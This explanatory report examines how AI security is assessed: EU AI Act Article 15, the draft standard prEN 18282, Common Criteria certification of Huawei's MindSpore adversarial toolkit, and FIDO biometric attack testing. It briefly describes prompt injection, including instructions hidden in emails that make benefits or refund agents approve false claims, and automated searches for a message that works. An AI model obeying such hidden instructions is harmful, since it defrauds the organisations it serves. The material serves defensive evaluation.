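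A vendor normally chooses its notified body. The Omnibus made an exception for most systems from companies that also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. When one of these systems needs outside assessment, the company applies to the Commission, which assigns a notified body to do the work on the Commission's behalf. The company still pays but does not choose the assessor. This avoids one of the conflicts of interest in SOC 2 and AIUC-1, though only for the few systems that need outside assessment.

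A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are exempt if the vendor described them in its original documentation.

The vendor also depends on the AI developer for evidence, because it rents its language model and can't easily find out whether someone poisoned the model. The act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this duty, and developers of open-weight general-purpose models are not exempt from the duty. A small vendor can cite this rule when a large AI developer declines to answer its questions.

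### The draft standard, prEN 18282

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a standard to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Under the draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282), the vendor first describes the conditions in which its system operates, then identifies weaknesses and threats, decides which risks matter, and selects measures against them.

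The section on measures takes the five problems named in Article 15 and deals with each under the same five goals. If claimants submitted doctored images of payslips, the vendor of the benefits agent might meet the goals as follows:

- **Prevent:** train the model on altered payslips so that fewer of them fool it.
- **Detect:** flag images with unusual patterns of noise.
- **Respond:** hold the claim and pass it to an official.
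- **Resolve:** repair the weakness and recheck earlier claims.
- **Control:** cap the payments that the agent can approve, so that a successful attack costs little.

The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. Such criteria would give an assessor grounds to fail an agent that did badly under attack. But they may leave the vendor a lot of discretion. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the vendor can use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. The clause on acceptance criteria for tests shares one page with the clause on red teaming and the start of the next chapter, so there is little room for pass marks for different types of product. Vendors will probably set many of their own thresholds and defend them if an authority asks.

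The testing chapter looks more demanding. It covers tests for poisoning, adversarial inputs and leaks of confidential information, and the events in a system's life that call for testing. It also has a clause on what testers assume the attacker knows. Huawei's account of the attacks on its text-recognition service left out that assumption.

The draft defines two forms of prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker types instructions into the system. In the indirect form, the attacker hides them in a document or web page that the system reads later. Threats to generative AI have their own clause, which is at most two pages long.

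The draft standard, prEN 18282, does not cover ordinary IT security. Under the act's recital on cybersecurity, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies should also consider the underlying IT infrastructure. A vendor that followed the draft perfectly could therefore still fall short because of a badly protected database.

The draft went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. National standards bodies in 34 countries can comment on it at this stage. In mid-2026, the organisations expected to publish the final standard on 12 January 2027. It will become a harmonised standard under the act only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Even if the standard is published on time, less than eleven months will remain for the Commission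 to cite it and for vendors to apply it before the first deadline.

### What a vendor can rely on in the meantime

Article 15 will apply on the new dates even if no harmonised standard exists. A vendor can choose its own measures or follow the draft, and explain in its technical documentation why they suit the risks. Either way, it will have no presumption of conformity and will have to persuade the authorities that the product fully complies. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might help show that the vendor managed the work properly, but it creates no presumption that the product is secure.

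The Commission must publish guidelines on applying Article 15, and it can adopt common specifications as its own substitute for a missing standard. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42* describes two further routes. One is a certificate from a European cybersecurity certification scheme that the Official Journal lists for this purpose. It counts only for the requirements it covers, so a certificate for the agent's login system would not cover poisoned training data. The other route is compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act.

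### How the Cyber Resilience Act overlaps

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software, which it calls "products with digital elements". Most of it will apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's Article 15 starts to apply to listed uses. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, starting with an early warning within 24 hours, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*.

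The benefits agent might not fall under this law. The law generally does not cover a service that runs entirely online, unless a covered product needs that service to work. If the vendor supplied the agent as software that the benefits office installed, the law would probably apply.

Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* reproduces the rule that a high-risk AI system can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet those of the Cyber Resilience Act. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must also cover the level of protection that Article 15 demands. A vendor with good encryption and prompt updates would therefore still need evidence about poisoning and adversarial examples to make the declaration honestly. The Omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find, not to change its effect.

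For a product covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act's assessment procedure normally covers the cybersecurity requirements of both. This would let many vendors assess their own products under both laws. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 78* explains that the rule must not lower the level of assurance for critical products, so there are exceptions. The Cyber Resilience Act lists important and critical products, such as identity management software, and some of these must still follow its stricter procedures even if they are also high-risk AI systems.

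The two laws are less clear about prompt injection. A message that reliably makes the agent approve false claims looks like an exploited vulnerability, which the manufacturer would have to report within a day, but it may not be fixable with an ordinary software update. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act left its interaction with the AI Act to possible later guidance, according to Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

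### ETSI's baseline standard and the British code

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to retirement and include testing before release. ETSI, a European standards organisation best known for telecommunications, based a technical specification and then a European standard, EN 304 223, on the code.

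EN 304 223 sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems in general, so the retailer could require its vendor by contract to follow the standard, even though Article 15 probably does not cover the refund agent. For the benefits agent, the standard would be a sensible starting point, but following it would not give the vendor a presumption of conformity with Article 15. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for that purpose, and prEN 18282 is the one meant to cover cybersecurity.

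### Could existing certification schemes cover AI?

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has studied whether it is feasible to certify AI under the EU's existing cybersecurity schemes. Its preliminary finding is that those schemes could be extended to cover AI. One candidate is EUCC, the EU's scheme for certifying IT products, which is based on Common Criteria.

ENISA's finding may conflict less than it seems to with the 2023 argument by Anisetti and colleagues that no existing scheme could be adapted to machine learning. Authorities could keep a scheme's accredited laboratories, oversight and rules for withdrawing certificates, and add new methods for examining training data and attacking models. Anisetti and colleagues found those methods missing, and ENISA's finding does not supply them. If an extended scheme included them, a certificate could help a vendor show compliance with Article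 15.

New European certification schemes have been slow to arrive. The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a proposal to replace the law behind the schemes, describes the certification framework as stalled. It aims to speed up the development of schemes and keep them better maintained. The default time for developing a scheme would be 12 months, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission's new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act*. Certification under the framework would remain voluntary.

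A year would be quick, given that prEN 18282 alone has run more than eight months late. A scheme for AI would also need a tested method for judging attacks, and setting a deadline does not guarantee that one will be ready.

The proposal would also allow a scheme that certifies an organisation's overall cybersecurity, which the Commission calls its "cyber posture". Certification could spare companies from proving the same things under several European laws. For someone buying an AI product, the scheme would have the same limits as ISO/IEC 27001.

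The proposal would also let the EU identify countries that pose cybersecurity concerns and rely less on their suppliers in critical supply chains. The arguments for and against this are much the same as those about American proposals to exclude Chinese models.

### An EU evaluator that will not certify

In its July 2026 action plan, the European Commission noted that most leading organisations that test AI models before release are outside the EU. It plans to support an EU evaluation capacity in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity. The evaluators would examine advanced general-purpose models and their developers' safeguards. Developers who need an outside evaluation could then choose a European evaluator.

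The Commission states in a footnote that this capacity will not be a conformity assessment body. Its evaluations can help an AI developer comply with the rules for general-purpose models, but they cannot replace a notified body's assessment of a high-risk system. The rules for the most advanced models deal with systemic risks, such as a model helping criminals carry out cyberattacks. A model that refuses every such request could still follow an instruction hidden in a claimant's email.

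The results could still help the vendor of the benefits agent if the AI developer shared them. A finding that attackers can easily remove the model's safeguards would be a good reason to limit what the agent may do.

Under the action plan, ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre would also run a separate testing platform, which the Commission wants by the end of 2026. Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure would use it to try out AI for defensive work, such as finding and repairing vulnerabilities. The Commission does not intend it for checking whether general-purpose models comply with the AI Act.

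## How is machine learning software evaluated under Common Criteria?

Common Criteria differs from most of the audits and questionnaires described so far because an evaluation laboratory tests the product itself. Huawei received certificates for version 1.2 of MindSpore, its software for building machine learning models, in 2022 and for version 1.9 in 2024. Both certificates cover tools for attacking and hardening image-recognition models, but not customers' own models. Huawei's own test results determined the pass marks, so a pass shows that the tools perform roughly as Huawei described, not that a hardened model is difficult to fool.

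### From product to certificate

Suppose the vendor of the retailer's agent wants a Common Criteria certificate for another of its products, a photo checker that classifies returned goods as damaged or intact.

The vendor first chooses the target of evaluation, which is the exact product, version and configuration to be evaluated. The target might include the model and the program that receives photographs, but leave out the server they run on. The evaluators then assume that the server is secure. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's study of how evaluations go wrong, warns that a vendor can define the target so narrowly that it excludes the features customers rely on most.

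Next, the vendor writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should resist, the assumptions about how customers will run it, and the security requirements the vendor claims it meets. The evaluators check only the claims in this document.

The vendor can base its security target on a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for a whole type of product. Users or groups of users usually write these profiles, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022). The profile for web browsers, for example, has requirements for handling cookies securely, deleting browsing data and isolating the process that displays pages (*Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, 2019). A profile makes certificates comparable, since every browser that follows it must meet the same requirements. Profiles are optional in most of the world, but the American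 scheme requires one, so a vendor cannot get a certificate there for a type of product that has no approved profile.

Functional requirements describe what the product does, such as locking an account after five wrong passwords. Vendors normally take them from a catalogue in the standard and fill in details such as the number of attempts. ISO (2026) intends the catalogue to cover the common needs of many IT products. Assurance requirements describe the evidence that the vendor must supply and the checks that the evaluators must make.

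An evaluation assurance level (EAL) is a predefined package of assurance requirements, graded from 1 to 7. At EAL2, evaluators study the product's interfaces and basic design and run their own tests. At EAL4, they must also examine some of the source code and the security of the vendor's development sites, and consider a somewhat more capable attacker. A plus sign after the level means that the vendor has added a requirement to the package, which for MindSpore was a procedure for handling reports of security flaws.

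A high EAL means that evaluators examined the vendor's claims closely, even if those claims were modest. If the vendor of the photo checker claimed only that the login page locks after five wrong passwords, the product could in principle reach EAL4 without anyone testing it on altered photographs.

The evaluators install the product in the laboratory following the vendor's manual, run the tests, and search public sources and the vendor's documents for possible weaknesses. They then try to exploit what they find. As Patel points out, the evaluation method cannot prescribe a step for finding an unknown flaw, so the depth of this work depends on the evaluators' skill, curiosity and remaining time.

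The evaluators describe their work in a technical report, which stays confidential. A certification body reviews it, issues the certificate, and publishes the security target with a short certification report. According to Patel, the process takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Huawei began the security target for MindSpore 1.9 in July 2022 and received the certificate 21 months later.

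This procedure suits products whose behaviour a vendor can list. If a security target names twelve encryption methods, an evaluator can connect to the product and record a failure if it supports only nine. A photo checker has no such list of correct answers. Patel considers it an open problem to decide what a functional requirement for a classifier should assert and how an evaluator should test it.

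### What Huawei chose to have evaluated

Huawei avoided part of this problem by submitting a toolkit instead of a classifier. The certified product combines the open-source MindSpore library with MindArmour, which contains tools for attacking and hardening models, and MindInsight, which displays training progress.

Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) limits the evaluation to two ways an AI developer can use the toolkit, both in image recognition: attacking an unprotected model and hardening a model against such attacks. Training and running ordinary models are out of scope, although these are the main reasons to use MindSpore. The evaluation also leaves out "the individual models themselves". If the vendor of the photo checker had built it with MindSpore, the certificate would provide no evidence of how well the checker resists an altered photo of a vase.

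MindArmour also includes tools for protecting the privacy of training data and for using automatically generated inputs to find errors. The security target describes these tools over several pages, but none of its requirements covers them. A reader who stopped after the product description could easily think the laboratory had tested the privacy tools.

The document lists only one threat, an adversarial example that looks unaltered to a person. It omits data poisoning, model theft and training data extraction. It also omits prompt injection, which does not apply to the image classifiers in question.

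Huawei also makes three assumptions about the toolkit's users:

- They run it on securely configured computers, so that attackers cannot reach the data stored on those machines or sent between them.
- They use MindArmour's functions properly, train on a trusted dataset, and check the format of each input before the model processes it.
- They do not retrain the model while it is in use.

The assumption that the data is trusted excludes poisoning from the evaluation. This is reasonable for a toolkit, because Huawei does not control the photographs its users collect. Patel observes that a vendor may have a good reason for each responsibility it hands to the customer, but that handing over enough of them can leave an evaluation with little substance. Somebody still has to check the photographs, so a buyer of the photo checker would need separate evidence of where its training photographs came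 from.

### The requirements Huawei wrote for AI

The Common Criteria catalogue had no suitable requirement covering attacks on a model. Vendors may write their own requirements in such cases, so Huawei created a class called FAI, for artificial intelligence. It contains two requirements with blanks to fill in.

The attack requirement, FAI_DLA.1, requires the toolkit to implement a named attack that, given stated knowledge of the model, reduces the accuracy of named types of model by a stated amount. The defence requirement, FAI_DLD.1, has the same form, but the toolkit must keep accuracy above a stated level. Huawei names the privacy of training data and the confidentiality of the model as possible targets in its description of the class, but it wrote requirements only for accuracy.

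Huawei listed eleven techniques in the attack requirement. Five use the model's internals. The simplest of these is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel once, in whichever direction increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent, which Huawei also used on its text-recognition service, takes several smaller steps of this kind. The other six use the model's outputs, for example by breeding altered images over many generations and keeping the most successful.

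The tests use two well-known models. LeNet5 is a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and ResNet50 is a larger one that sorts the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. Without an attack, LeNet5 classifies 98.73% of test images correctly and ResNet50 classifies 94.93% correctly.

Nobody outside the project had set objectives for evaluating an AI framework, so Huawei and the evaluation laboratory, SGS Brightsight, worked them out together. The announcement on the MindSpore website presents this as an innovation that future evaluations can use as a standard. In it, Zhang Kaifan, an executive at the laboratory, said that AI products and their security functions had not yet been defined. The laboratory knew what it could test, but it was judging the toolkit against objectives it had helped choose. A protection profile would have come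 from outside the project.

### How the pass marks work

For each attack, Huawei measured the model's accuracy on the altered images and called the result *x*. When the evaluators repeat the test, the attack passes if accuracy falls below

*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*).

Huawei's single-step attack reduced LeNet5's accuracy to 0.3766. The pass mark is 0.5013, which is that accuracy plus a fifth of the difference between it and 1. The evaluators therefore need to see errors on more than 49.87% of the images, which is 80% of the 62.34% error rate in Huawei's own test.

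A weak attack can meet the formula's pass mark. One of the eleven techniques, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for a very small change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. It reduced LeNet5's accuracy to zero but left ResNet50's at 0.6438, which gives a pass mark of 0.7150, so an attack that left ResNet50 correct on 71% of the images would pass. In the paper that Huawei cites for this technique, Carlini and Wagner fooled comparable unprotected models on practically every image, so Huawei's settings for ResNet50 were probably poor. An AI developer who uses the toolkit to look for weaknesses could therefore think a model is robust when the attack was just weak.

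The accuracy figures are also hard to compare. Scattering black and white specks over the photographs, which requires no knowledge of the model, reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 0.0962, far below the result of the Carlini and Wagner attack. But Huawei set no limit on the number of specks, and with enough of them a person could not recognise the photograph either. The gradient attacks do have a limit, which on CIFAR-10 is a change of at most 8 to each colour value on a scale of 255.

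The pass mark for defences is 80% of Huawei's own result. Both defences are forms of adversarial training, one using images from the single-step attack and the other using images from a five-step attack.

| Model | Attack used in training and test | Accuracy under attack, before hardening | Accuracy under attack, after hardening | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | Single-step | 0.3766 | 0.9351 | 0.7481 |
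| LeNet5 | Five-step | 0.1152 | 0.9393 | 0.7514 |
| ResNet50 | Single-step | 0.1598 | 0.6041 | 0.4833 |
| ResNet50 | Five-step | 0.0000 | 0.4355 | 0.3484 |

The hardened ResNet50 classified 43.55% of the images correctly under the five-step attack, and a repeat of the test would pass at anything above 34.84%. Both figures are higher than the unprotected model's 0% and what guessing among ten categories would achieve. However, the defence can still pass when the model misclassifies almost two-thirds of the attacked images.

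Hardening also makes the model less accurate on unaltered photographs. ResNet50's accuracy on them fell from 0.9493 to 0.8349, which is still above the pass mark of 0.6679. A photo checker that only just met the pass mark would misjudge about a third of the retailer's honest claims.

Some tolerance is sensible because training involves chance, so two runs of the same method rarely give identical results. But the pass mark depends on the vendor's own score. Suppose one vendor's defence scores 0.60 and another's scores 0.20. The first needs 0.48 when the evaluators repeat the test, so it fails with 0.45. The second needs only 0.16, so it passes with 0.17. These marks help check that a result is repeatable, but a buyer cannot use them to compare products.

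The 20% tolerance could also hide outdated figures, because a result copied from an older version would pass unless the newer version performed much worse. Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022) gives the same results for both defences as the document for version 1.9, to four decimal places. Huawei may have fixed the random choices in training so that every run gave the same results, or it may have copied the numbers. Patel describes copying from older security targets as a common source of false claims.

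### What the laboratory did

In both evaluations, SGS Brightsight did the testing in Delft, under the Dutch certification scheme. The certification body was TÜV Rheinland Nederland in 2022 and TrustCB in 2024.

According to *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* (Brown, 2024), the evaluators reviewed Huawei's test records and repeated all of its test cases. They added tests to confirm the software version and to see how well the toolkit's adversarial examples worked on other models. The tests on other models were useful because a tool could be tuned to do well on LeNet5 and ResNet50 but still do badly on others.

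The penetration testing took six weeks. The evaluators hardened models with the toolkit, then attacked them with adversarial examples from other AI frameworks. This partly makes up for a weakness in Huawei's own tests, which tried each defence only against the attack it had trained on. Brown reports that the evaluators found no exploitable vulnerabilities.

The evaluators reached that finding by judging the toolkit against its security target. Huawei's own figures show the hardened ResNet50 failing on more than half of the images, but the security target treats such a result as normal. An attack would presumably have counted as a vulnerability only if it did considerably better than Huawei's.

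Adversarial examples calculated from the hardened model's internals are much harder to resist than examples made for another model and reused. Brown's report does not specify which kind the evaluators used or how many they tried. Those details would be in the confidential technical report.

*Certification Report MindSpore 1.2* (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022) describes the same six weeks and the same type of attack for the earlier version. For the higher level in 2024, the evaluators looked more closely at the design and at Huawei's development sites, though for the sites they largely reused three existing audits. Judging by the published reports, the attacks on hardened models hardly changed, although a buyer might have expected the rise from EAL2+ to EAL4+ to mean stronger attacks or a more robust model.

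The higher grade is also less widely recognized internationally. Members of the worldwide recognition arrangement generally accept each other's evaluations only up to EAL2, unless the product follows an internationally agreed protection profile. Brown notes that a separate agreement provides wider recognition in Europe.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

Even in 2022, robustness researchers would not have accepted Huawei's published tests as proof that a model resists attack. Huawei's attack used only five steps. Madry and colleagues, whose 2017 paper Huawei cites as its source, used up to 20 steps in their own tests on CIFAR-10. For handwritten digits, they used up to 100 steps and repeated the attack from several random starting points. A longer search usually finds more images that fool the model, so 0.4355 probably overestimates ResNet50's accuracy against a determined attacker.

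By 2022, researchers who published a defence for image classifiers were usually expected to test it against AutoAttack, a free set of four attacks released in 2020 that adjusts its own settings. This keeps a defence from looking good only because someone configured the attack badly, as may have happened with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Researchers also wanted to see adaptive attacks, in which someone who knows how the defence works designs an attack to defeat it. Many published defences had failed such tests after doing well against standard attacks.

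These expectations still apply, and researchers now have similar ones for defences against prompt injection. The MindSpore documents are outdated by comparison. Every published attack that Huawei cites in the 2024 security target dates from 2020 or earlier, and AutoAttack is not among them.

The defences were better chosen than the tests. Adversarial training with a multi-step attack is one of the few defences for image models that kept much of its benefit against stronger attacks. Training with a single-step attack has a worse record, since the resulting models can resist that attack and still fail against a multi-step one. Huawei tested the single-step defence only against single-step attacks, so its figures cannot be used to detect this problem.

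### In defence of the evaluation

SGS Brightsight, an independent laboratory, checked the stated claims of Huawei's MindArmour toolkit by repeating all of Huawei's tests. An AI developer who downloads the toolkit wants to know that the function labelled "projected gradient descent" carries out that method and produces about the advertised effect, and the laboratory confirmed this. Comparing the new results with Huawei's makes sense for this purpose, because the same code with the same settings should behave in much the same way. Requiring a fixed level of robustness would make less sense, since the outcome depends on each user's model and data.

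Huawei also published far more than most of the vendors discussed earlier. Its security target gives the models, the datasets, most of the attack settings, the results and the formula for each pass mark. The criticisms above would not have been possible without these details. The software is also open source, so anyone who doubts a figure can try to reproduce it. The retailer could not check an AIUC-1 certificate or a SOC 2 report this way.

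This defence has a limit, because Huawei claims more than working tools. One objective in its security target is to provide a model with "high image classification accuracy" under attack. LeNet5's 93.93% could fairly count as high, but ResNet50's 43.55% could not. The evaluation accepted both because each was compared with its own measured result, and nobody had defined "high". If an outside party had written the requirements, it might have insisted on a numerical threshold.

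The certificate is therefore good evidence for an AI developer choosing a toolkit but poor evidence for the retailer choosing a photo checker. If the vendor says it used EAL4+ software, the retailer should ask for the results of attacks on the finished checker, including the number of attack steps and the permitted size of the changes to each photograph. It should also ask how many genuine photographs the hardened checker gets wrong.

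### A protection profile for AI

A protection profile could set the threats and pass marks that the vendor would otherwise choose. At the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome on 1 October 2026, Ilyes Azouani, who directs AI testing at the French company CLR Labs, presented a proposed profile for machine learning systems of any kind. It is modular, which in Common Criteria usually means a common core with additions for particular types of product.

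*Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026) proposes a different approach from the one taken with MindSpore. According to its summary, current methods concentrate on exploiting the model itself. The profile instead uses vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing to target AI-specific assets, which it takes from the draft European standard prEN 18282.

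For the retailer's agent, such assets might include the model's weights, the vendor's instructions and the returns policy that the agent consults. A penetration tester could try to break into the system and rewrite the policy so that every request qualifies for a refund. Evaluation laboratories already have the skills for this, and the result is clear because the tester either changes the policy or does not. Evaluators also do not have to define correct behaviour for every possible email.

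The profile's weakness is that some attacks use only the agent's ordinary input and leave its weights, instructions and policy untouched. For example, a customer can hide an instruction in an email, or a claimant can alter the pixels in a photograph of a payslip. The profile would help against these attacks only if it also treated the agent's decisions as an asset and required testers to try to corrupt them. A profile based on prEN 18282 could include such tests, because prEN 18282 covers adversarial examples and prompt injection. The profile would then have to specify how many successful attacks are too many, a question Huawei answered with its own measurements.

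If the EU accepted certificates based on a finished profile, vendors could use them as evidence for Article 15, but that will not happen soon. The conference summary refers to prEN 18282 as the harmonised standard, but the standard is still a draft, and revisions could require changes to the profile.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, started a group with French evaluation laboratories in 2025 to develop methods for products that contain AI models. The group has produced general approaches based on Common Criteria, with some extensions, and wants international approval for them, according to ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026). The approaches are not tied to particular uses or assurance levels, so they are widely applicable, but someone would still have to decide what a photo checker or a refund agent must withstand.

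The international standard may also gain its own AI requirements. ISO is drafting ISO/IEC 26160, which would give evaluators guidance on applying existing checks to AI and add a class of functional requirements for it. Vendors could then use an agreed class, whereas Huawei wrote its own. The project formally began in February 2026, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 26160*, a page from the German standards body DIN. A related project covers how to score the difficulty of attacks on deep learning.

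The committee responsible for both projects is also reconsidering the target of evaluation. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement to CCUF* (2025) lists AI and cloud services among the products that may not fit the existing concept, which assumes a product installed on the customer's premises. One option under study is to redefine the term. The retailer's agent would be hard to fit under any definition, because the vendor does not control the rented model inside it.

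## Which machine learning products face numerical pass marks?

Face and fingerprint recognition products must meet numerical limits on successful attacks to earn certification from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes alternatives to passwords. China also sets percentage pass marks for generative AI services, but these apply to the content a model generates and barely test whether it withstands an attack. Vendors do not set the pass mark in either case, whereas Huawei set its own for MindSpore.

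### Photographs, masks and fake fingers

Suppose a benefits office lets claimants prove their identity online by photographing an identity card and taking a selfie, and a model checks whether the faces match. A fraudster with a stolen card could hold up a photograph of its owner, wear a paper mask of the owner's face or play a video of the owner on a tablet. These are presentation attacks, in which someone shows a sensor a copy of another person's features. Fingerprint readers face similar attacks using fake fingers cast in gelatine.

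Many products use a detector to decide whether the camera sees a live person and a matcher to decide whether it is the right person. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing these defences, measures three error rates:

- the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), which is the share of attacks of one type that the detector accepts as genuine;
- the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), which is the share of genuine users that the detector rejects as attacks;
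- the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which is the share of attacks of one type that get past both the detector and the matcher.

ID R&D, which sells such detectors, gives an example with 10,000 genuine samples and 1,000 attacks. The detector rejects 420 of the genuine samples, for a BPCER of 4.2%, and accepts 4 of the attacks, for an APCER of 0.4%. The matcher then stops one of those four attacks. The other three get through, for an IAPAR of 0.3%.

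The standard explains how to measure these rates but lets others set the pass mark. The test laboratory iBeta allowed attackers a 1% success rate in its Level 2 test of detectors, according to its *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022*. That test used five types of attack, with up to $300 of materials for each, and 750 presentations in total. FIDO allows higher rates but tests more types of attack, so a product that passes one test could fail the other.

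### How FIDO tests a product

The current rules, in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), work as follows:

1. An accredited laboratory enrols 15 people of varied ages.
2. It selects 14 types of attack. Six are Level A, which a layperson can prepare within a day, such as a printed photograph from social media. Eight are Level B, which take more skill or up to a week, such as a paper mask. The laboratory tailors four of the Level B attacks to the product's technology.
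3. It makes one fake of each type for each person, 210 in all, and checks their quality, for example by trying them on a system with no attack detection.
4. It tries each fake ten times, which gives 150 tries for each type of attack and 2,100 overall.

FIDO has two pass marks for the biometric component of a device such as a phone. The lower one allows each type of attack to succeed in at most 15% of tries (22 out of 150), and the higher one allows at most 7% (10 out of 150). FIDO also certifies products that compare a selfie with an identity document, under a programme launched in May 2024 (FIDO Alliance, 2024). These products must meet the 7% limit for every type of attack and an overall limit of 4%, or 84 successes in 2,100 tries.

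The percentages reflect judgements about what is acceptable and achievable, and FIDO has changed them several times. In a January 2018 draft, it wanted most types of attack to succeed less than 20% of the time and all of them less than 50%. It moved to 7% in 2020 and added the 15% level a year later. The editors of the current rules include someone from iProov, which sells face verification, so the industry helps write the test its products must pass. International standards have moved closer to FIDO's approach. ISO/IEC (2024) added FIDO's requirements to its standard for testing mobile devices and raised the recommended minimum from three types of attack to six.

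FIDO does not test Level C attacks, which include silicone masks and the most sophisticated deepfakes. In 2023 it added simpler deepfakes, played on a screen in front of the camera, to Levels A and B. The laboratory also gives the vendor its recipes and materials well in advance, which makes the test fairer and easier to repeat. However, this lets the vendor practise against them, whereas a fraudster would attack without notice.

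FIDO sets a stricter limit for accidental matches, where an impostor simply presents their own face or finger. At its strictest level for device components, these may succeed at most once in 10,000 tries. The 7% limit for attacks is 700 times higher. A vendor that advertises only the accidental rate therefore tells buyers almost nothing about how well the product resists masks, and FIDO warns that this rate does not describe a dedicated attack.

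### What 150 tries can prove

If a type of attack never succeeds in 150 independent tries, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 2%, by the same arithmetic as in the test with 149 emails. FIDO uses a shortcut called the "Rule of 3", under which the upper limit after *n* tries without a success is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 80% confidence, which FIDO uses for accidental matches, the 3 becomes 1.61.

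A product can pass the 7% limit even if ten attacks succeed. Its measured rate is then 6.7%, but the laboratory can rule out only true rates above about 11% with 95% confidence. For accidental matches, FIDO requires the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the limit. For attacks, it compares only the measured rate with the limit, so a product can pass even though its true rate may be above 7%.

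Testing 14 types of attack removes much of that benefit. If every type had a true success rate of 7%, the product would have about a 52% chance of passing on any one type but almost no chance of passing on all 14. If every true rate were 3%, it would pass on all 14 about 92% of the time. For this reason, FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limit.

All these figures assume that the tries are independent, which is doubtful when a tester presents the same mask ten times. FIDO asks for some natural variation between tries, but a good mask may still work nearly every time and a bad one never. If each mask either always worked or never did, 150 tries with 15 masks would provide only as much information as 15 tries, and zero successes would show only that the true rate is below about 18%.

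The successful attacks could also all involve the same person. Under the face verification rules, a product could pass even if eight of the 14 types of attack worked every time against one of the 15 people. That would be 10 successes for each of the eight types and 80 overall, within both limits. A claimant who shared whatever traits caused those failures would have little protection. Publishing anonymized results for each test subject would let buyers see whether the failures were concentrated in this way.

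### Attackers repeat what works

As with the 149 emails, a pass mark limits only the average success rate across the attempts a laboratory chose, but attackers look for the method that works best.

Even a simple attacker can raise the chance of success by trying again. FIDO limits face verification to five tries, but turns this limit off during testing so that the laboratory can finish its work. If a mask succeeds 7% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.93^5, or about 30%. The benefits office therefore can't conclude from the 7% limit that 93% of fraudsters fail.

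Attackers who learn from each try do much better. If one in 10,000 possible messages always made the retailer's agent pay an undeserved refund, a tester who sent 150 random messages would have a 98.5% chance of seeing no successes and could correctly report a success rate below 2%. A fraudster whose program sent 30,000 different messages would have a 95% chance of finding one that works, and could then reuse it with a 100% success rate or post it online for others.

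More random tests would help only a little. The tester would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of finding such a message, and more for a rarer one. A tester who studies the agent's replies and adjusts each message could find a weakness much sooner, but the tries would no longer be independent, so the 2% limit would not apply.

This problem is less severe for masks. A fraudster needs a picture of the victim, has to make each mask by hand, and gets only a few tries before the system blocks the account. By contrast, sending another email costs almost no money, and a message that works on one copy of an agent will often work on others.

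### Injected video and a pass mark of zero

In an injection attack, a fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds a video directly into the software, for example through a virtual webcam. The video might be a deepfake of someone who turns their head when asked. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories, which tests biometric products, says these attacks are harder to start but easier to scale than attacks with masks, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*.

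FIDO's January 2025 rules required face verification vendors only to document their protections against injection, and required laboratories only to check the documents. Allgrove said in early 2026 that FIDO had since added injection requirements to its certification of device components.

Europe has had a test specification for detecting biometric data injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, since November 2024. It includes a binding annex on how to decide whether a product passes, according to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*. ISO is developing an international standard from it. An early draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), does not require evaluators to make a large number of attempts. One successful attack identifies a vulnerability, and repeating it successfully shows that an attacker could exploit it. The draft sets no percentage as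 a pass mark. In Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, one expert contrasts the IT security tester's question, "did I get in or not?", with the statistical approach of biometrics testers.

This rule is appropriate for defending against attackers who repeat what works, because a method that succeeds twice in testing will probably succeed again. The result depends on how thoroughly evaluators test the product, so the draft sets minimums. The "substantial" level requires at least ten types of fake sample, two injection methods and 25 person-days for the whole evaluation. The "high" level requires at least 15 types, three injection methods and 30 person-days. Evaluators must include types and methods that the product's security target does not list, which makes it harder for a vendor to prepare only for known attacks.

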